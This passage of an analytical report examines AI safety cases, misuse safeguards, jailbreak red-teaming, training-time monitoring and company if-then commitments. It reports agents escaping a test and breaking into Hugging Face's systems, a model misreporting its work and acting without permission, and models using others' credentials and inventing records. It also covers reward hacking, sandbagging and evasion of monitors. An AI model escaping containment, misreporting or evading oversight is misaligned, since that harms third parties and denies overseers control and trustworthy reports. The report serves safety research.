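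DeepMind expected the argument to hold for Gemini's immediate successors over about four months, but did not tie this period to any measurable condition. The reviewers point out that awareness of context and good planning also make a product more useful, so a developer will be working to add the abilities that the argument assumes the model lacks.

The review took longer than most recent gaps between Anthropic's or OpenAI's releases, but much of what it found did not depend on Gemini's scores. Before training began, reviewers could have asked for a definition of severe harm, a description of the deployment and better reasons for the stealth premise. They report that many of their eventual concerns were evident on first reading, and that with closer contact they might have sent the case back quickly. This is some of the best available evidence for reviewing a branch early, though it comes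 from a single case that the reviewers saw only after publication.

### How far inability claims still hold

Developers can largely no longer argue that their strongest models lack dangerous cyber capabilities. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold, the level above "High". In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to a small group of vetted customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical and that the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

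OpenAI said its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. Expert staff used the model, so these figures don't measure how much it would help a data analyst. They still far exceed what one would expect of a cybersecurity apprentice, and Mozilla's ratings and fixes provide some outside confirmation.

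Another test came close to the infrastructure example in the cyber template. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes an executive at the security company Dragos, which gave an OpenAI model access to a mock power plant and very little information. He said the model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data from the plant's protective equipment. This was a laboratory test by a company working with OpenAI, but the result would make it difficult to argue that the model lacks the capability.

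GPT-6 Cyber also illustrates why an inability argument should no longer apply once a model is trained further. OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing, so the extra training seems to have added skill as well as removed refusals. Smaller or older models may still qualify for the low branch if nobody gives them similar training.

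Developers still make inability claims about scheming but now combine them with other kinds of claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Seven more claims follow, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would also undermine the cyber template, because Goemans and colleagues assume gradual progress when they treat fine-tuning as a check on sandbagging.

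The position in biology is less clear. Anthropic's general-purpose Fable model has biology safeguards, so the company isn't relying on inability alone. The safeguards don't prove that the model is dangerous, because Anthropic may have added them as a precaution. In the August report, Anthropic also updated its threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can make an inability claim true or false without any change in the model. The developer and reviewer should therefore write the threshold into the branch before training, so that a later policy change doesn't affect which argument applies.

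## The branch for capable models that rely on safeguards

Once tests show that a model could help attackers, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep the added harm small. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (May 2025), by researchers at Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, works through such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than some threshold T to expected annual harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars.

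The developer supports this with three claims:

- The assistant cannot add serious risk except by helping novices along one known route.
- The safeguards, and the developer's procedures for maintaining them, keep the risk from that route below T.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The claim about a single route is itself an inability claim, but most of the new work concerns the safeguards.

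### Measuring the barrier

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs separate AI classifiers that block suspicious requests and answers. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. It updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to resist them.

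To measure how much the safeguards slow an attacker, experts first write a set of requests that someone following the harmful route would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to longer periods.

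The estimate is cautious only if the red team gets past the safeguards faster than real novices would. The developer therefore hires contractors with a record of this kind of work, pays bonuses for success and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Red-teamers may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order.

The developer tests account bans separately, because banning red-teamers would keep interrupting their search. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds time to their score. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

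### From extra effort to expected harm

Extra effort prevents harm only if it makes attackers fail or give up. The example case estimates this effect with an "uplift model", which has the following inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
- p(t), the chance of success after time t, with separate curves for no assistant and for an unprotected one
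- Q, the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant
- E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, taken from the red team's curves

Expected yearly harm is then R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. Safeguards change the result by delaying the attacker's progress:

p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q)

An attacker facing safeguards needs the usual working time plus the evasion time to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is the harm expected with the protected assistant minus the harm expected with no assistant. The printed formula for the harm expected with no assistant mistakenly uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, which would make the uplift negative for any safeguard that worked. The definitions show that it should use the curve for no assistant.

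Some invented numbers for Heron illustrate the model. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success if it persists long enough. An attack requires answers to 100 requests, and an unprotected Heron would answer five a day. Safeguards add 60 days to the time this takes.

| Situation | Days needed | Groups that persist that long | Expected yearly damage |
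|---|---|---|---|
| No Heron | 100 | 2% | $2 million |
| Heron without safeguards | 20 | 50% | $50 million |
| Heron with safeguards | 80 | 5% | $5 million |

The safeguards cut Heron's uplift from $48 million a year to $3 million. Doubling the number of attempts or the damage per attack would double both figures. An error in the estimated evasion time can have a larger effect. If the safeguards add only 20 days, an attack takes 40 days. If a fifth of the groups persist that long, the uplift is $18 million, six times the original estimate. The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are, which the developer has to estimate by surveying experts.

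*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes its uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also lists assumptions it describes as partly false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious parameter values. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but an assistant that made attacks easier would probably attract more attackers. A developer that is too cautious, however, will keep raising false alarms and restrict useful products unnecessarily.

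### Keeping the claim true after release

Far more people look for weaknesses in a released model than in one under test. The imaginary developer therefore keeps the red team working for as long as the model is released, with access to whatever jailbreaks attackers could find or buy. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

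To check whether a month is short enough, the example case simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Attackers start at random times, and on a chosen date someone releases a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and then advance as fast as someone using the unprotected assistant. Expected harm rises gradually because the attacks take months. With the example's settings, it crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears, which leaves two months to spare after subtracting the one-month response time. If the response time starts only when the developer identifies the problem, the developer has at most those two months to identify it.

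Both numbers are illustrative. The month is arbitrary, and the three months depend partly on assuming that a jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to attack. A one-month response would be far too slow for harms that take only days, and the example case leaves such harms as an open problem. Heron faces this problem because its harder tests are break-ins that take a professional several days. Its medium branch already ends when a working jailbreak becomes public, but the developer and reviewer should also agree on how quickly the developer must then cut off access, and a limit of hours would be easier to defend than one of weeks.

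### What can be prepared on earlier models

| Part of the argument | What the developer can prepare early | What has to wait for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts, damage and patience | Expert estimates | Revisions if the model opens a new route to harm |
| Identity checks and bans | A full evaluation, reusable while the checks stay the same | Usually nothing |
| Help from the unprotected model | The test method | The success curve and the number of requests |
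| Refusals | Training data and methods | Whether this model refuses reliably |
| Classifiers | Training and tests on earlier models' answers | Whether they recognise this model's harmful answers |
| Red-teaming | Contracts, bonuses and grading rules | The evasion curves |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Alert rules, staffing and speed of response | Whether the monitors notice this model's misbehaviour |

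The table suggests that a developer can build most of this branch in advance but complete less of the evidence than that would imply, because both curves that determine the uplift come from the new model.

Tests of response systems are among the easiest to reuse. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026 for halting research jobs. Every job needs authorisation each time it requests output from a model, and output stops within 35 seconds after someone revokes that authorisation. If Control Room fails, all requests for output fail too. The delay comes from how the system handles a large volume of requests, so it should not depend much on which model is running. However, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used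 the system.

Monitoring is harder to test in advance because the monitor has to recognise what a model is doing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports one such test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with expanded monitoring, which alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The result is useful, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, so the replay tested it on a failure the company already knew about. The replay also couldn't test how a new model might react to being monitored.

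### Why old evidence may not cover a stronger model

A safeguard can work as well on a new model as on the old one and still leave too much risk. Suppose Heron's successor gives such good answers that an attack needs only 25 requests instead of 100. Evading the safeguards still takes 0.6 days per request, or 15 days, and the attack itself takes another 5. The total of 20 days is the same as for Heron without safeguards, and the expected damage returns to $50 million a year. The developer could truthfully report that the barrier was as strong as before, so a template should state the highest level of capability for which a given barrier is enough.

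Evidence about a model's own behaviour transfers even less reliably. The example case assumes that the assistant behaves in use as it did in testing, partly because language models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety tests. This is another inability claim within the safeguard argument, and progress in AI could make it false even if the safeguards stay the same.

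OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. "Alignment" here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI also reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, which helps a developer choose between two models. But a safety case also has to show how often the chosen model will misbehave, and a ranking doesn't provide this.

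Greater capability doesn't guarantee better alignment either. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, which suggests it blamed the training that followed rather than the base model itself. If so, favourable alignment results for one finished model are weak evidence about another, even one built on the same base.

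A reviewer could reasonably accept old evidence about identity checks or shutdown speed after confirming that nothing relevant has changed, but refusals, classifiers and alignment need new tests on each model. A developer that plans only to confirm earlier results may not leave enough time for these tests.

### Safeguards while capabilities are still changing

During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools while its abilities are growing, so it could cause harm before anyone has chosen a branch for its release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

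The developer therefore needs a rule for deciding when to apply safeguards to an unfinished model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a simple one in OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026. The rules applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the rules to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert was for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

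OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof. That was sensible, because the tests that might provide it also require running the model. OpenAI also used smaller training runs to test its safeguards before starting its largest planned run. It should learn more from these runs than from tests on last year's model, although the larger run might still produce abilities that the smaller ones did not.

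On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express, the accompanying guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning and group the technical safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring.

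The alignment measures mainly concern what training rewards. Developers should check training tasks for opportunities to "reward hack", or score well without doing the task as intended, and penalise models that exploit them. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and stop training if the rate passes a set limit. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing. For containment, developers should repeatedly use partly trained versions of the new model to attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

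*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes other guidelines. Several senior leaders, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as in grading or training another model, so that they can undo the effects.

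These are mostly good precautions, but listing them doesn't show that they are sufficient. For instance, a developer that sets a limit on how often models recognise tests also needs to explain why results below that limit are trustworthy. thezvi similarly doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That rule would improve a safety case, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the model is misaligned, even though it is also evidence that containment works.

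### Evidence from training to release

By November, OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into a requirement. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. Approval doesn't establish how strong the argument is. The approved documents probably fell short of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, since OpenAI had called full safety cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier.

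OpenAI examines both the model and its safeguards in safety reviews between research, internal use and external release, and it relies on different protections at each stage.

| Stage | Main protections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes, monitoring and no live internet access for frontier training | Attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models, and alignment tests during training |
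| Internal use | Alignment, limits on access and live monitoring | Results from research, and a review of whether the protections suit the model's new access |
| External release | Alignment and controls built into the product | Results from internal use, and a further review for the wider group of users |

The balance changes because a model becomes more useful as it gains access to more systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that staff can connect an internally deployed model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure. A strong sandbox is therefore good evidence that research can safely continue, but it is weak evidence that internal use is safe, because the model will then be working outside the sandbox. Each stage needs its own branch of the argument, or at least its own top claim.

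OpenAI judges alignment by combining fixed tests with observations from training and internal use. It also has other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. This "adversarial auditing" has found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records. OpenAI plans to make it a core source of evidence for safety cases but has not yet done so. The company also monitors how models behave in real work, but monitors can miss misbehaviour, and its researchers' tasks may differ from customers'.

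Outside assessors have started to examine some of this evidence. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organisations, whose first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

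- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A developer and reviewer could write these claims before a model exists, so they are a promising outline for the high branch. The claims also depend on each other. If OpenAI could not detect subversive reasoning, a clean record in internal use would be much weaker evidence, because the monitors might have missed attempts at subversion. Nobody can know how a new model behaves in internal use until that use begins, so the developer needs some other basis for allowing that use.

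Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, so it may finish after a newer model has replaced the ones it studied. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

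## If-then commitments as branching safety arguments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, mitigation Y will be in place or work will stop. AI companies have published such promises since late 2023, in the safety policies that most resemble a capability-conditional template. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He saw it partly as a compromise. People who expect dangerous AI soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive can expect the promise to require little more than testing.

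### Tripwires, limit evaluations and delay

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and may store its parameters only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

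Karnofsky doesn't think every harm needs a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, would require difficult mitigations and could do enormous damage. His rough test for damage is a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing over $100 billion. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks could respond to early incidents by improving their defences. His six candidates are:

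- advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to build far more damaging weapons of this kind
- greatly improving such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for a given effect
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research

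The most direct test of the first tripwire would be to give volunteers equipment and a model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that someone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers would then design cheaper proxy tasks to test abilities that the limit eval requires. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the tripwire capability, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has it.

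Developers can do some of this work before training. Karnofsky suggests an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over Slack, while a control group works without the expert. The transcripts would show where novices need the most help, and testers could turn the novices' questions into automated tests.

### One commitment written out as an argument

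The weapons commitment can be written as two branches. The steps it leaves unstated are in italics:

- Below the tripwire, the model cannot give a novice a substantial chance of success. *A model that cannot do this does not add unacceptable risk.* The developer may therefore release it.
- Above the tripwire, users cannot get the advice and terrorists cannot get the parameters. *With those protections, the remaining risk is acceptable.* The developer may therefore release it.

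The first unstated step is doubtful. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI. A model that raises this to 9 per cent is still below Karnofsky's tripwire, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from one every five years to almost two a year. Karnofsky places tripwires partly by asking where mitigations would prevent enough damage to outweigh their expense and the loss of AI's benefits. This is a reasonable way to decide when to adopt difficult protections, but it doesn't establish that a model is safe without them. The low branch therefore also needs an estimate of how many people might try and how much the model would help each of them.

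Karnofsky recommends a safety margin, so that the mitigations are required once tests suggest the model is close to the tripwire. A wide enough margin would also cover the model in the example, but the developer can't say how wide it must be without making the missing argument.

The difficulty of the second unstated step depends on how Y is worded. Karnofsky describes Y as a result, which is that a determined attacker would reliably fail. If the developer can show this, most of the safety claim follows, but showing it is hard. He suggests approving safeguards only if a red team fails to break them. The developer must then explain why real attackers would do no better and how long the safeguards will last. The example safeguard case tries to answer both questions. Other commitments describe Y as a list of controls, such as classifiers and identity checks. Such a list is easier to verify, but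 the developer must still argue for the whole second step.

### What three companies' frameworks require

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all grew out of this approach but now differ considerably. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company has since decided to rewrite, and OpenAI's newer rules for research. It also uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's release rule, published in 2025.

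| Company | What triggers a change | What the company must then do | What argument it must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in a field such as cybersecurity | Have adequate safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | An approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent |
| Anthropic | One of four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research | Follow its own published plans, and delay work only in certain competitive situations | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when a new release is significantly more capable |
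| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Hold back external and large-scale internal release until a governance body approves | An adequate safety case for each level the model has reached |

Google's rule is the closest to a capability-conditional template, because release depends on the argument. But in 2024, as Karnofsky noted, its framework did not specify which mitigations went with which level. Choosing mitigations case by case lets staff fit the argument to the model, but it leaves much of the argument unwritten until the model exists. OpenAI's levels set a standard for safeguards, but its safety cases for research apply to individual jobs, so they don't provide one outline argument for High models and another for Critical ones.

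Anthropic comes closer to outlining branches by describing, for each threshold, the "strong argument" that a frontier developer should make. At the lower weapons threshold, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model. For misaligned AI, the argument can at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unless others do.

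Anthropic's policy also shows how hard it is to settle the details early. The first version, in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of safeguards, but left level 4 and above mostly undefined. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because its methods couldn't support such precise predictions. In March 2025, it gave up a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, partly because dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups.

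By 2026, Anthropic considered lists of controls for future models too rigid and preferred to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. This suggests that developers can agree on a branch's main claim early but should expect to revise the tests and safeguards. This flexibility weakens the selection rule, because the developer can again pick convenient tests after seeing the results. An outside reviewer could reduce this risk by approving any change before the developer runs the new test.

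### A cheap test that triggers expensive ones

Thorough tests for every danger would be a heavy burden for a company whose models are well behind the best. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such developers, with blanks for them to fill in. A developer may treat its model as "pre-frontier" only if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set marks on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
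- It also scores below set marks on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must start the more thorough tests. One of the simpler tests is a multiple-choice exam on laboratory procedures, for which METR gives reference scores of 79 per cent for human experts, 73.1 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4 per cent for its older GPT-4o. If a developer sets its threshold at 50 per cent and its new model scores 55, it must then run, for example, a human uplift experiment on safe tasks that resemble weapons work, even though the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

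The general benchmarks are useful because a model that is weak at most things is probably weak at dangerous things too. Specialised training breaks this link, which is why the third condition excludes it. METR's example sets the marks by the frontier of early 2024, when the best models probably still lacked the abilities in question. A developer in late 2026 should compare its model with the last generation that testers found harmless, even if that means paying for more tests. The current frontier includes a model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, so a model could be well behind it and still be dangerous.

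In the draft's second stage, the developer must write a safety case before scaling up a leading model. The safety case must argue that the next round of training won't take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary protections, and a third party must approve it. The developer repeats the thorough tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development. METR warns that this stage may not be demanding enough for the leading companies.

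### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best test so far of the premise that a template would bind its developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had included "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge.

In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay work in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model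 can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match their safety.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is a likely situation given how often the lead changes hands. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard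 to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed for more capable models.

The policy also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose influence and the ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes another justification, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any selection rule with a burdensome upper branch has this problem. Removing the burden is one remedy, and having outside testers decide which branch applies could be another.

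Critics see the change as a broken promise. One of them, commenting on Karnofsky's post about it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical essay, examines how much the company benefited from people's trust in commitments it later abandoned. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who says he had called the policy empty all along.

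Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in the same post that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". His reply addresses the charge of deception better than the worry about reliability. A reviewer who had based a template on the old pledge would have lost the template's most important guarantee, whether or not Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw the pledge.

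The timing also counts against relying on such pledges. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) noted in its policy's version log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals continue, has not yet arisen. So it removed the pledge when it was becoming more likely to matter, though this doesn't show that its stated reasons were insincere.

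The policy still had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers against weapons misuse, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its newer, non-binding goals have also produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule. However, Anthropic assesses its own progress on these goals, and meeting this one was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a release would have been.

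Anthropic's remaining binding commitments are mostly procedural. It must publish its reasoning, record changes to the policy and commission a yearly check that it followed its procedures. An external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer may publish its disagreements, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part is the automated research threshold, the rules on external review and delay may soon get their first real test.

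### Reinterpreting old alarms

A company can also weaken a commitment without withdrawing it by deciding that behaviour that once seemed alarming is now normal. Suppose that in 2020 a developer had promised to pause if its models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done very similar things, including inventing the records that OpenAI's audits found. Some critics conclude that developers should now honour the promises they would have made in 2020 and pause until safety researchers agree on which protections are necessary.

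The best reply is that nobody ever agreed on the wording of these hypothetical commitments, so a critic can choose whichever trigger current models have met. People also learn which warning signs matter. For example, Anthropic originally treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level first specified, did not require them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. A pause in 2020 would also have prevented little harm, because the models of the time were weak, and it would have delayed safety research that needed stronger ones.

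Outsiders still struggle to tell whether a developer has learned something or lowered its standard. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the automated research threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It explained that the threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That reason is coherent, but a reader who worries about any dramatic contribution from AI could reasonably object. A template should therefore record why each threshold was chosen, and a change should apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. Critics could then argue about a dated decision instead of guessing what the developer would have promised earlier.

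### Security that a company may be unable to provide

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes a different problem. A developer that promises extreme security in advance may lack the resources or knowledge to provide it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies on these frameworks. Some companies doing frontier AI research have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping all other work and reassigning the entire staff. At the highest security levels, where the attacker is a state, experts disagree about whether a company could keep its model safe at all.

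One answer is to specify the attacker and the required result early, leave the technical controls open and start work long before the threshold. Painter has seen commitments lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that weak security could delay their next model. But even a requirement that specifies the attacker can change just as it takes effect. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

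This answer doesn't help if the protection is impossible. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that promises to stop until it has such security may have to stop indefinitely while its competitors continue. Painter thinks developers will probably feel pressure to cross their own red lines in that situation.

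Painter and Karnofsky both discuss an escape clause for this case. In Painter's version, a developer may continue if it believes that the risk from AI is already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. It must then notify the authorities, call for government intervention, and make clear to its employees and the public that the danger is real and immediate. Painter mainly wants to prevent companies from pretending that the risk is still under control. If several companies admit that they are crossing lines they wish everyone had to respect, governments at least know what rule to impose.

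An escape clause of this kind could be a branch in a template, but it would need a different top claim. The developer would be arguing only that releasing its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, not that the model is safe. Anthropic now allows for this argument. If it uses the argument when the overall risk is high, it must compare itself with competitors and report its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Without a clear label, outsiders could easily mistake such a release for one supported by a safety case.

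Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI laws and argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

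## Risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

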